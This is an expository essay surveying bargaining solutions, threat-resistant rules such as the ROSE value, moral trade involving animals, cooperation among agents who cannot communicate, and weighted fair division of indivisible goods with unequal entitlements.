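Stuart Armstrong thinks equal weights can give a powerless party too much. In *Gains from trade*, he imagines a meeting between the New Republic, which controls a galaxy, and a slug that may own one leaf. If an arbitrator puts both utilities on a 0–1 scale and adds them up, the slug gets a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production. Armstrong expects the Republic to refuse.

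He also notes that the Republic combines the preferences of countless individuals, so it makes no sense to give it the same weight as one slug. This problem comes from counting parties instead of beings, and it would arise even if the Republic had no power.

Armstrong's *Mutual Worth Bargaining Solution* scales each party's utility by what control over the other party would be worth to it. Each party's utility is 0 at the fallback and 1 if it could make all of the other party's decisions. The arbitrator then maximises the sum of the two utilities. The Republic could gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, so a leaf is worth 1 on its scale. The slug could gain a galaxy, so on its scale a galaxy is worth 1 and a leaf almost nothing. The Republic's preferences therefore dominate the total.

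Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, pointed out the strange consequence that an agent who starts with slightly more can end up with everything. Suppose Alice owns 51 units and Carol owns 49, and both have linear utility. Alice could gain at most Carol's 49 units, so each unit counts as 1/49 on Alice's scale. Carol could gain at most Alice's 51, so each unit counts as 1/51 on Carol's scale. Each unit adds slightly more to the total when Alice has it, so the rule gives her all 100. Under Nash's solution, each would keep what she brought, because moving units between them creates no joint gain.

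The rule can also give a party a reason to refuse a gift. Another commenter imagined someone offering Alice 10 more units and Carol 14 more before they trade. Both would be richer, but Carol would now own 63 units and Alice 61, so Carol would get everything. Alice should therefore turn down the offer.

Armstrong accepted Wei Dai's result and replied that any rule that maximises a sum will usually pick one end of a straight frontier. Real frontiers curve because people have diminishing returns, so he expected such results to be rare. He also argued that parties who don't know whom they will meet should accept some risk of losing, because they are about as likely to gain from a lopsided deal as to lose from one.

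This reply assumes that good and bad encounters balance out. But if Alice has 50 units and is equally likely to meet Carol, who has 51, or Dave, who has one, she would lose all 50 to Carol but could win only one from Dave. Armstrong said he was assuming complete ignorance about whom one might meet. He also suggested a version of the rule that never leaves anyone below their fallback. That version would leave Alice and Carol where they started.

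Another of Wei Dai's examples suggests that the rule doesn't measure power. Alice and Bob own one unit each. Alice's utility is linear, while Bob values units beyond his first only a ninth as much and doesn't want more than 1.9 in total. Control over Alice's unit is worth 0.1 to Bob, so the rule multiplies his utility by ten and gives him 1.9 of the two units. Bob gets more because he wants little from Alice, although he is no more powerful than she is. The rule could also give a high weight to a slug that cared about almost nothing except its own leaf.

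Parties would also have an incentive to pretend to be like Bob. Armstrong (2013) argues in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that liars can, in some situations, exploit any bargaining system that produces efficient outcomes and meets a few other assumptions.

### Power when everyone counts equally

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, holds that compromises are necessarily weighted by power. Even if each side values every organism equally, "those with more power get more of what they want."

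He imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists competing for control of the future. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while the welfarists want to reduce suffering in the wild, even if this eliminates most habitats. Each side assigns 100 to winning and 0 to losing, so its fallback is worth 100 times its chance of winning. Both sides can gain by compromising, for example by keeping the large animals that ecologists care about most and removing many of the insects.

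Tomasik supposes that if the welfarists get a utility of w, the ecologists can get 100 − w²/100. With equal chances of winning, each side's fallback is 50, and Nash's solution gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the welfarists' chance falls to 20%, their utility drops to about 33 and the ecologists' rises to about 89. The animals feel just as much in both cases, but they aren't parties to the bargain, so what happens to them depends on who speaks for them and how much power those people have.

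A weak party can improve its share if it can easily do something that a stronger party values. In another example, one side wants to make paperclips and has two-thirds of the power, while the other wants to make staples. If the staple-makers could put paperclips inside their staples, they could offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources.

Tomasik's claim is convincing for parties that want incompatible things and can fight over them. But if every powerful party wanted each organism to count equally, and they agreed on the facts and on what is good for an organism, they would have nothing to bargain about. Power determines how much influence each party's values have, so a weak being can do well when the powerful care about it.

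### Threats

A party can also gain by making the other side's fallback worse. When utility is linear and the parties divide 100 units, Nash's solution gives A

50 + (A's fallback − B's fallback)/2.

Suppose both fallbacks are zero, and A then gains the ability to destroy 40 units of B's welfare if the talks fail. B's fallback becomes −40 and A gets 70 units, the same as if A's own fallback had risen to 40 instead. If carrying out the threat would also lower A's own welfare by 10 units, A still gets 65.

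Gauthier dismisses such threats because rational parties never carry them out. Binmore replies that what the parties agree on depends on what would happen if they failed to agree. But he also thinks a threat works only if it would be rational to carry it out once the talks had failed. At that point A has no reason to give up 10 units to hurt B, so B can ignore the threat unless A can commit to it.

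Threats are harder to dismiss when carrying them out wouldn't hurt the party making them. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, discusses a rule that splits the gains equally after each side has chosen a fallback to improve its bargaining position. If A can do something that A doesn't care about but B would pay $1,000 to avoid, A can demand $500 for not doing it, so the rule rewards parties for inventing worse ways to hurt each other.

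Diffractor suggests using only fallbacks that each side would choose if talks broke down, given what the other side would do. A's option to hurt B then doesn't matter if A has a better option. But a situation can have many such fallbacks, some better for A and others for B, and it isn't clear how to choose one. The idea also becomes ambiguous with more than two parties, because the fallback for one group depends on whether everybody else cooperates.

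Diffractor later proposed the *ROSE value* (short for random-order surplus extraction), which tries to remove the gain from threats. For two parties that can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. Imagine that A moves first and that B will respond in whatever way is best for B. A pays B just enough to choose the response with the highest total instead, and keeps the rest of the gain.
2. B then offers A the same amount to join in the best plan overall, and keeps whatever is left.
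3. Repeat the calculation with B moving first, and give each party the average of its two results.

Suppose only B has a choice. One plan earns B $41 and A nothing, and another earns B $20 and A $60. A should pay B $21 to choose the second plan, which leaves B with $41 and A with $39. Now suppose B gets a button that destroys $30 of A's property. Pressing it wouldn't earn B anything, so B's best alternative is still worth $41 and A still pays $21. Under the rule that rewards threats, the button would be worth $15 to B.

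The table shows A's units when A and B divide 100 units and have linear utility.

| Situation | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall back to zero | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A can get 40 units without a deal | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| A can destroy 40 units' worth of B's welfare if there is no deal | 70 | 58.3 | 50 |

Under the ROSE value, a fallback matters only because it limits how much the other side can ask for. If the total is 100 units and A has 40 of its own, A won't accept less than 40, so B can't ask for more than 60. A threat by A that doesn't lower the most B can ask for leaves the division the same, because A could already ask for everything.

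Diffractor describes the ROSE value as threat-resistant but not threat-proof. A button that hurts B equally whatever B does has no effect on the value. But A can still gain through extortion, by taking an action that spoils all of B's options except giving in. The gain depends on how much A gets from B's surrender, not on how much harm A could do, so extreme cruelty is less useful. Diffractor also found that some bargaining problems have several ROSE outcomes, so the parties would have to bargain again over which to use. Diffractor was unsure that the formula was the right one, partly because it didn't follow from more basic assumptions about how agents behave.

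Removing threats can also hurt people who aren't threatening anyone. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away. Throwing it away earns him nothing, so the ROSE value gives him about a cent, even if the ingredients cost a dollar. He can avoid the loss by agreeing on a price before he bakes. A hen can't make such an agreement before she lays an egg, so a rule that ignored threats could leave her with almost nothing.

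## When the parties disagree about what a being is worth

Parties can bargain over a being as well as over grain, and they may value that being differently. Suppose B keeps a hen and A wants to set her free. A would trade up to 6 units of grain for her release, and B would accept anything above 2. Both have linear utility, and if they can't agree, B keeps the hen.

If A values a hen at 6 and buys it at price p from B, who values it at 2, A gains 6 − p and B gains p − 2. Nash's solution picks the price that maximizes the product of these gains. That price is always halfway between the two values, so here it is 4 and each gains 2. If A's value rises to 10, the price rises to 6 and each gains 4. If both value the hen at 6, the only price both would accept is 6, at which neither gains, so there is no deal.

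An arbitrator who assumes that A and B value the hen equally would see no reason to move her and would miss the trade. That assumption doesn't follow from the equal worth of beings, because the hen's moral worth is a fact about her, while the values 6 and 2 describe what A and B would give up for her.

The gains also don't measure how the hen fares. If B kept her as a pet and A wanted to make soup, the same values would produce the same price and the same gain for each party.

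### The being's own interest

Now suppose A values the hen's release at 2 and B values keeping her at 6. No price suits both, so B keeps her. But if release is worth 5 to the hen herself, on a scale comparable with the other two, then releasing her is worth 7 in total, compared with 6 for keeping her.

An arbitrator who discounts the hen's welfare could still side with B. If each point of her welfare has weight w, release wins only when 2 + 5w > 6, which means w must be above 0.8.

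Making the hen a party to the bargain, with a spokesman to negotiate for her, doesn't free her either. The three parties could gain 1 unit in total from her release, and Nash's solution would give each a third of it. A would have to pay 1.67 units and the hen 4.67, so that B received 6.33. But the hen has nothing to pay with, not even the future wages a human captive might promise, and A won't pay more than 2.

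The seat matters much more if the hen goes free whenever the talks fail. B must then buy the right to keep her, but keeping her is worth only 6 units to B, which can't cover the 5 she loses and the 2 A loses. If keeping her were worth 9 to B, a deal would be possible. B could give her better housing worth 5.67 to her and pay A 2.67, and each of the three would gain two-thirds of a unit. Most people would reject such a deal for a human captive because they don't think any payment gives B a right to keep a person. Someone who thinks hens have similar rights would reject it for her too.

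### Counting concern for others

The total of 7 may count the hen's welfare twice. If A wants her released only because freedom would be good for her, A's 2 units repeat part of the benefit already counted in the hen's 5. Without them, release is worth 5 and keeping her is worth 6, so the arbitrator should side with B. But if A would enjoy watching her in the garden, that pleasure is part of A's own welfare and belongs in the total.

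The value A places on the hen's release will often combine concern for her with some benefit to A. One way to separate the two is to ask how much A would pay if A could never find out what happened to her. That amount reflects A's concern for the hen, and the rest is the benefit to A.

Ronald Dworkin made a similar distinction in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises it, a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin held that equal consideration requires respecting people's personal preferences about goods and opportunities but ignoring their external ones, to avoid double counting. Harsanyi also seems to have excluded altruistic preferences from social choice for the same reason.

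Without such a rule, popular beings would count for more. Suppose a panda and a rat would each gain 5 from the same medicine, and ten people care about the panda enough to add 1 unit each. The panda's claim is then worth 15 and the rat's 5, although their needs and moral worth are the same. The rule can also help an unpopular being. If 4 of B's 6 units come from a conviction that hens belong in barns, and only 2 from the eggs, the arbitrator should compare only those 2 with the hen's 5 and release her.

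However, ignoring external preferences makes sense only if the arbitrator counts the hen's interest directly. In a bargain between A and B alone, her interest affects the outcome only through A's concern for her, so ignoring that concern would give her interest no weight.

*A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* shows how double counting can make a bad deal look unanimous. In its model, what a person tries to maximise is

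uᵢ = xᵢ + wᵢⱼxⱼ + wᵢₖxₖ + …,

where the x's are each person's own welfare and wᵢⱼ is how much person i cares about person j. Two parents consider buying their child an expensive toy. It would add 10 to the child's welfare, and paying half the cost would take 9 from each parent's. Each parent cares about the child as much as about themselves, and not about the other parent. Each therefore sees a net gain of 1, and the child wants the toy, so all three agree. Yet their total welfare falls by 8, because both parents have counted the same 10 points as a reason to pay.

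Everyone involved can welcome an outcome in which more is lost than gained overall only if at least two of them lose out personally. For example, two rescuers might each give up 9 units to free a hen, who gains 10. Both may be glad they did it, although together they gave up 18.

B's reported value can also include concern for the hen already. Suppose keeping the hen is worth 8 to B personally, but B gives her loss of 5 a weight of 0.4, so B subtracts 2 and reports 6. Comparing that 6 with her full loss of 5 would count part of the harm twice. The primer suggests multiplying the harm by 1 minus the weight B gives it, which here is 0.6 × 5 = 3. B's 6 then exceeds the harm by 3, the same margin as between B's personal 8 and the hen's full 5. The rule is exact when everyone's welfare is on one scale. The primer's justification is more tentative when harms are measured by what people would pay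 to avoid them, since a poor victim can't pay much.

### Moral trade

In many trades of this kind, the parties disagree about morality. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat, since he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty.

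Paul and Victoria each make a small sacrifice for something they consider much more important. Paul gives up a convenience so that several hundred dollars a year go to the poor. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to charities for the poor and wouldn't give 1% for that cause alone, but the deal roughly doubles what she does for animals.

Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the example of the hen, A and B make such a trade if A gives B grain out of moral concern and B just wants it. Ord calls this kind of trade mixed, because B's gain isn't a moral one. In a pure moral trade, both parties think the result is morally better.

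Victoria and Paul can trade without agreeing on how much an animal counts. An arbitrator who added up welfare would have to give animals a weight, perhaps by averaging Paul's zero with Victoria's figure. The trade works because Paul will give up meat in return for less than it would take Victoria to prevent the same suffering in other ways. He would have less to offer if he already shared her view.

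People can trade even when they want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Because the donations would roughly cancel out, they both give to Oxfam instead. The trade can still work if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. To each of them, the two original donations together then seem as good as $500 for their own side, so both prefer $2,000 for Oxfam if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side.

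In a harder case, two people could achieve more by working together on one project, but each slightly prefers working alone on their own project to joining the other's. Ord suggests that they choose the project by lottery, or that the person whose project is chosen donate to a charity the other prefers. The terms depend on how the parties bargain, so Victoria might have paid half a percent or two percent instead.

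Moral trade can be expected to improve things only according to the views of those who trade. Ord acknowledges that it could make things worse according to other people's views, or according to the correct moral view if there is one. He thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, partly because many trades will also please outsiders. That is reasonable when the outsiders are people with moral views, but a hen can't offer a trade, so she depends on somebody like Victoria having something that somebody like Paul wants.

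### Exaggerated concern and hens kept for ransom

The party that is paid gains by exaggerating its concern for the being, and the party that pays gains by understating it. In the trade at 4 units, B can raise the price to 5.5 by claiming to value the hen at 5 instead of 2, and A can lower it to 2.5 by claiming a value of 3. If both lie in this way, B appears to value the hen more than A does, and they miss a trade that would have gained them 4 units in total.

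If an arbitrator adds up the values the parties report and nobody pays, A gains by exaggerating its own. Making A pay for the release discourages this, but it favours the rich, as does any method that measures value in money.

Even honest reports would be a problem if a party could change what it wants. It could make itself fonder of the hen, raise the hen's true value to it from 2 to 5, and collect the higher price. In *the meeting of their minds*, a thread of the online fiction Project Lawful, a character named Keltham plans to destroy the world unless its gods stop the torment of souls in Hell. He could dull his distress at this plan but doesn't, because caring less would make him readier to carry it out and the goddess Pharasma might regard the change as extortion. A similar rule for the hen would ignore any change B made to its preferences because of the bargain.

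B might also acquire beings to sell their freedom. Ord imagines someone who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Suppose B has no use for a second hen but can buy one for 1 unit. If A would pay up to 6 to free her, Nash's solution sets the price at 3, and B makes a profit of 2. If B does this ten times, A pays 30 units to free hens that B wouldn't otherwise have caged.

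Ord doubts that such incentives could make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers made things worse. But rescuers may not find out, since A may never see the hen that B buys to replace the freed one.

Some commitments would reduce these incentives:

- A could refuse to pay for any being that B acquired after a date in the past. B's second hen would then cost 1 unit and earn nothing.
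- A could pay no more than the being is worth to B apart from the sale. The price would be 2 for the original hen and zero for a hen that B bought only to sell.
- B could promise not to replace a freed hen and put down a deposit that B loses by breaking the promise. If a replacement would be worth 1 unit to B after its cost, and A has a one-in-four chance of finding out, any deposit above 4 units is enough.

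The refusal is hard to keep because, once B has caged the second hen, A would still gain by paying for her, and she suffers if A refuses. A might therefore leave the decision to an organisation with a public rule, so that no seller expects an exception. The price limit removes the incentive to cage hens for profit, as does a fallback that ignores threats, but someone has to find out what the hen is worth to B.

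The deposit is a form of the escrow Ord recommends for *factual trust*, or trust that the other side is doing what it promised. Victoria also needs *counterfactual trust*, or trust that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Ord thinks contract law can't help here, since even Paul can't be sure what he would have done. The problem is smaller when a deal covers a short period, such as a year, and when the parties know each other well enough to trust each other's honest guesses. A fixed date is more useful for telling whether a stranger acquired a hen in order to sell her, since a shorter deal doesn't make that any easier.

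### Trading with agents who can't communicate

Escrow, payments and promises all require contact between the parties. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Johannes Treutlein considers agents in parts of the universe so far apart that they cannot affect or even contact each other. An agent's choice can still be evidence of what similar agents choose. If two identical computer programs each decide whether to cooperate, the choice of one indicates the choice of the other. So an agent who helps a distant stranger's cause has some reason to think that similar strangers are helping its own.

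This reasoning is controversial, since helping doesn't cause anyone to help in return, and it works only if such agents exist and are similar enough. But it isolates the question of weights. The agents may value different beings, and each has to work out alone how much the others' values should count.

In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Suppose Alice wants to help humans and Bob wants to help animals. Each unit that either of them spends on Alice's cause gives her 1 point of utility. If either spends s units on Bob's cause, he gets √(2s) points from it, so his returns diminish separately for Alice's spending and for his own.

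Without cooperation, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. If each moves one unit to the other's cause, Alice still gets 10 but Bob gets 4.24. The swap helps because Alice's first unit does much more for animals than Bob's last unit would have.

Treutlein proves that agents must all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities to use up every opportunity for a mutually beneficial swap, provided that their contributions add up and the Pareto frontiers have no kinks. If Alice's weights differ from Bob's, they can still find a swap that helps both. Many different sets of shared weights meet this condition.

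| Rule | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 10 | 3.16 |
| Sum with multipliers of 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Nash with equal exponents | 11.3 | 3.84 |
| Nash with exponents of 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob | 11.7 | 3.63 |

Multipliers of 1 leave Bob with less than he could get alone, even though they look fair. Rescaling the utilities to equal variance doesn't reliably solve this. In another of Treutlein's examples, two agents' utilities already have the same variance, and both get 0 if each follows its own interests. The outcome with the largest sum gives one agent −1 and the other 3. The first agent can't get more than 0 from any combination of actions, so it should refuse every compromise.

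For this reason, Treutlein first chooses the outcome, using Nash's solution with each party acting alone as the fallback, and then derives the weights from it. In Alice and Bob's case, a point of Bob's utility counts about 1.9 times as much as a point of Alice's.

Agents who can't talk also need a rule that strangers would arrive at independently. Treutlein thinks Nash's solution is a good candidate because it is simple and follows from plausible axioms. He adds that searches find over ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but admits that this may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first. Its popularity among human economists is weak evidence about what distant strangers would choose.

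Equal exponents rest on an axiom of anonymity. Treutlein finds the axiom plausible, but it can treat agents alike even if one contributes far more than another, and he thinks how much each agent contributes should matter for fairness. If some agents gain a lot and contribute little, the others might also do better by cooperating only among themselves. Exponents of 2 and 1, as in the table, would instead match Alice's and Bob's resources.

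Another possibility is to weight values by how many agents hold them. Suppose two agents care only about animals and another cares only about humans, and cooperation creates 1 extra point of utility for them to divide between the two causes. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each cause half. Nash's solution gives animals two-thirds because two of the three agents care about them. Treutlein prefers this result because two agents with different goals would also get two-thirds between them.

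*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that aims to reduce suffering, proposes that each value system should gain equally relative to how common and powerful its supporters are. It also gives extra weight to values that are usually hard to promote, so that agents take the rare chances to promote them.

The post warns against choosing a rule for its convenience. Supporters of a popular cause might decide that everyone should do what most value systems favour, and expect distant agents to decide the same. But agents with unusual values don't have the same reason to choose that rule, so the popular group's choice is poor evidence of what they will choose. This limits self-serving weights in a way that ordinary bargaining does not, but only if agents notice their own bias.

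Whether an agent should compromise also depends on how many other agents it thinks share its values. Suppose that by compromising, an agent loses 1 point for every other agent who shares its values and gains 5 for every one who doesn't. The compromise is worthwhile only if more than a sixth of the other agents have different values. An agent who thinks nearly everyone shares its values will expect to find few trading partners, however generous the terms.

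As in Tomasik's compromise between ecologists and welfarists, the weight goes to the agents who hold a value, not to the beings they care about. If the two agents who care about animals care only about mammals and birds, fish get nothing from the compromise, no matter how many there are or how much they suffer.

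## Unequal entitlements when goods cannot be split

Treutlein's distant agents need shared weights because each must decide how much a unit of another agent's utility counts. Fair-division theorists avoid this comparison. They assign each party an *entitlement*, the fraction of the whole it has a recognised claim to, and check whether each party has enough by its own valuation.

Suppose A and B are dividing some grain and timber, and A's entitlement is 2/3 while B's is 1/3. Out of 100 points, A values all the grain at 60 and all the timber at 40, and B values them at 20 and 80.

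*Weighted proportionality* requires each party to value its own bundle at no less than its entitled fraction of everything:

vᵢ(i's bundle) ≥ wᵢ × vᵢ(everything).

Here vᵢ is party i's valuation and wᵢ is its entitlement, and the entitlements add up to 1. A needs at least 66.7 of its own points, and B needs at least 33.3 of its own.

*Weighted envy-freeness* compares each pair of bundles:

vᵢ(i's bundle)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(j's bundle)/wⱼ.

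If A is entitled to twice as much as B, weighted envy-freeness requires A to value A's bundle at least twice as much as B's, and B to value B's bundle at least half as much as A's. "Envy" means only that an agent's bundle fails their condition, so the term also applies to agents without feelings, such as a shell company.

If A takes all the grain and a quarter of the timber, A values its own bundle at 70 and B's at 30, while B values its own at 60 and A's at 40. The division passes both tests, and it would still pass if we multiplied all of A's points by ten, because they appear on both sides of A's inequalities. A super-beneficiary therefore can't claim more by citing how much welfare it gets from timber.

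With two parties, weighted proportionality and weighted envy-freeness are equivalent if each party's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items and every item is allocated. With more parties, envy-freeness is stricter. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, describe a facility for which Alice paid three-fifths of the cost and Bob and Charlie paid a fifth each. If Alice values her own time there at 60, Bob's at 30 and Charlie's at 10, she has three-fifths of the total value, as proportionality requires. But she still envies Bob, because she paid three times as much as he did and values her time at only twice as much as his.

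Most results in this field assume that values are *additive*, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. Diminishing returns change what an entitlement means. Suppose A and B split 100 units of grain, A's entitlement is twice B's, and each values x units at √x. Weighted envy-freeness requires A's bundle to be worth twice as much as B's. Doubling a square root takes four times the grain, so A gets 80 units and B gets 20. Maximizing Nash's product with the entitlements as exponents would give A 66.7 units.

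### Goods that come whole

When goods are divisible and values are additive, some division always passes both tests. But if A and B must divide a single tractor, one of them gets nothing. If A is entitled to two-thirds, a lottery that gives A a two-thirds chance of getting the tractor is proportional in expectation, though one party still gets nothing.

Even when agents have equal entitlements, deciding whether an exactly fair division of many items exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022, *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*). Researchers therefore relax the fairness tests, usually by allowing a shortfall of up to the value of one item.

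A division is *weighted envy-free up to one item* if any envy disappears when we ignore some single item in the other party's bundle:

vᵢ(i's bundle)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(j's bundle without that item)/wⱼ.

Suppose A is entitled to twice as much as B, and they divide four identical ploughs. Giving A three and B one passes, because removing one of A's ploughs would leave A with exactly twice as many as B. Giving them two each also passes, because removing one of B's would leave the same ratio. But giving A all four fails.

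Chakraborty and colleagues show that such a division always exists when values are additive. To reach one, the parties take turns picking their favourite remaining item, and each turn goes to the party with the fewest picks relative to its entitlement. A division that is also Pareto optimal always exists, although finding it can take longer.

Another method for equal entitlements has parties who envy each other in a circle pass their bundles around it, which makes them all better off. With unequal entitlements, this can make an envious party worse off. For example, if A is entitled to three-quarters of three identical items and has two, A envies B, who has one but is entitled to only a quarter of the items. Swapping bundles would leave A with one item instead of two.

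The guarantee also depends on additive values, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its items. When extra items are worth less to a party the more it already has, even a weaker version of the test can be impossible to satisfy. This is a serious restriction for food or medicine, where extra units often add less value.

### A failure of the weighted Nash product

Suppose a town with 70 residents and two hamlets with 15 each are dividing three identical generators. Their entitlements are 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, and each values every generator at 1.

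A division is *weighted proportional up to one item* if each party would reach its entitled fraction by adding one item that it didn't get:

vᵢ(i's bundle) + vᵢ(one more item) ≥ wᵢ × vᵢ(everything).

The town is entitled to 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 generators, so it needs at least two to pass the proportionality test. But the only division that is weighted envy-free up to one item gives each party one. If a hamlet had none, some other party would have at least two, and the hamlet would still envy that party even if we ignored one of its generators. So no division of these generators passes both tests, although with equal entitlements and additive values, any division that passes the envy test also passes the proportionality test.

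The weighted Nash product here is

v₁^0.7 × v₂^0.15 × v₃^0.15.

The product is zero if any party gets nothing, so it is largest when each party gets one generator. If generators were divisible, the same exponents would give the parties 2.1, 0.45 and 0.45. The town would fall short of 2.1 even with a second generator. The same happens whenever one of three parties has an entitlement above 2/3, even if it is 0.99. It can't happen when two parties divide identical items.

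*Picking Sequences and Monotonicity in Weighted Fair Division* (Chakraborty, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2021) shows that the weighted Nash product can fail this proportionality test. However, it always satisfies a weaker envy test, in which a party may either ignore one of the other party's items or imagine having a copy of it.

Some people may prefer one generator each, since a hamlet without one has no electricity. They may assume that a first generator matters more than a second, which the additive values rule out, or think that giving every party something matters more than entitlements. Counting residents favors the town, because with one generator each, 70 people would share the town's generator while 15 would share each hamlet's.

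The weighted Nash product gives a result that is harder to defend in another example, from *Fair-Share Allocations for Agents with Arbitrary Entitlements* (Babaioff, Ezra and Feige, 2021). Three parties divide two good items and a poor one. Everyone values each good item at 1. The poor item is worth nothing to the first two parties and a tiny amount to the third. All three can get something they value only if the third takes the poor item, so the weighted Nash product gives it to the third party, however large that party's entitlement is.

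### Rounding up and rounding down

The envy test and the proportionality test conflict because they favour different parties when items don't divide evenly. Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2021), in *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited*, make the choice of whom to favour explicit with a number x between 0 and 1. If party i envies party j, the test subtracts a fraction x of the value of one item in j's bundle from that bundle and adds the remaining 1 − x to i's.

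The choice of x matters because the test divides each bundle's value by its holder's entitlement. When a hamlet envies the town, ignoring one of the town's generators reduces the envy by 1/0.7, or about 1.4, while adding a generator to the hamlet's bundle reduces it by 1/0.15, or about 6.7. A higher x therefore protects agents with small entitlements, and a lower x protects those with large ones. Some allocation always passes the test for any single value of x, but for any two different values, there are cases where no allocation passes both tests.

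For each x, a picking sequence satisfies the test. It gives each turn to the party with the lowest (t + 1 − x)/w, where t is the number of items that party has already picked. Three of these sequences correspond to old methods of allotting seats in a parliament: Adams's (x = 1), Webster's (x = 1/2) and Jefferson's (x = 0). The table also includes the *weighted egalitarian* rule, which minimizes the largest shortfall below any party's entitled fraction, then the next largest.

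| Rule | Generators for the town and hamlets | Envy-free up to one item | Proportional up to one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| Webster | 2, 1, 0 | No | Yes |
| Jefferson | 3, 0, 0 | No | Yes |
| Weighted Nash | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | No |
| Weighted egalitarian | 2, 1, 0 | No | Yes |

For identical items, the weighted egalitarian rule always gives each party its quota rounded up or down, so the town, with a quota of 2.1, gets two or three. That makes the rule attractive for allocating generators or doses, though someone must still decide which hamlet gets none.

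Picking sequences have another odd property, which is that a larger entitlement can hurt a party. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example with five items:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First party | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Second party | 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Third party | 0 | 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Suppose the parties have weights of 2.2, 1.2 and 1. Under Jefferson's method, they pick in the order first, second, first, third, first, and the first party gets items 1, 3 and 4, worth 25. If its weight rises to 2.7, its second turn comes before the second party's first, and it takes item 2. The second party then takes item 4 and the third takes item 3, so the first party is left with item 5 and its total drops to 19. The weighted Nash product has an advantage over the picking sequences because a larger weight never makes a party worse off under it.

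### The AnyPrice share

We can also work out how much each party could reasonably demand, instead of relaxing the tests by one item. With equal entitlements, the usual answer is the *maximin share*. A party divides the items into as many bundles as there are parties, making the worst bundle as good as possible, and its share is the value of that worst bundle.

The maximin share doesn't work for unequal entitlements. If two parties with entitlements of 9/10 and 1/10 divide ten identical items, each has a maximin share of five. Babaioff and colleagues point out that an earlier weighted version can also fail, because a party entitled to 99% of 100 identical items would have a share of zero if there were 100 other parties.

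They propose the *AnyPrice share*. Each party's entitlement becomes its budget, and an imaginary adversary sets prices for the items that add up to 1. The party then buys the bundle it values most among those it can afford. Its share is the value it can secure whatever the prices are:

APSᵢ = min over prices p of max { vᵢ(S) : p(S) ≤ wᵢ },

where S is a bundle and p(S) is its price.

In their example, a party has a budget of 2/5 and values five items at 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The adversary sets prices that add up to 1. If the best item costs at most 2/5, the party can buy it. If it costs more, the other items cost less than 3/5 in total, so the party can afford the cheapest two of the three items worth 1. Either way, it can get at least 2. The adversary can prevent it from getting more by pricing each item at a fifth of its value, so the AnyPrice share is 2.

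The prices don't measure anyone's welfare. The budgets come from entitlements, so a party's actual wealth gives it no advantage. A party's share also doesn't depend on what the other parties want or how they divide the remaining entitlement among themselves.

In the generator example, the town's share is two generators and each hamlet's is zero, because the adversary can charge a third of the total for each generator. The share can thus be too weak to protect a small claim. Chakraborty and colleagues describe two parties with entitlements of 0.4 and 0.6 who both value one item at 40 and another at 60. Giving the first party the 40 item and the second the 60 item matches their entitlements exactly. But if each item costs half the total, the first party can't afford either, so its AnyPrice share is zero and the second party could take both items without violating that share.

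With two parties and additive values, both can always get their full AnyPrice shares. With three or more parties, this is sometimes impossible, even when entitlements are equal. Babaioff and colleagues prove that everyone can get at least 3/5 of their share. A party with an entitlement w above 1/3 can get at least 1/(2 − w) of that share, which is 3/4 if w is 2/3.

Their proof uses a bidding game in which entitlements again serve as budgets. In each round, the highest bidder takes as many items as it wants and can afford, paying its bid for each. Each party has a strategy that secures the guaranteed fraction however the others bid, so it doesn't have to trust them to report their values honestly.

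### Guarantees from 2026

Ezra and Garbuz (2026), in *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents*, still cite 3/5 as the guarantee for arbitrary entitlements, but prove that everyone can get their full AnyPrice share under two conditions. The entitlements must add up to at most 1 − ε, where ε is between 0 and 1/2, and none may be larger than

ε² / (2048 × ln(8/ε)).

If the claims add up to 90% of the whole, each must be smaller than about one part in 900,000. The theorem could apply to a very large population of separate claimants, but not to a town and two hamlets. The true limit may be much less strict, since the paper shows only that it can't exceed 13ε when ε is small.

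The guarantee can also be combined with lotteries. When all entitlements are small enough and add up to 1, a lottery can give each party at least its entitled fraction in expectation and a high probability of its full AnyPrice share. Another lottery ensures that every party always gets the share it would have with a slightly smaller entitlement.

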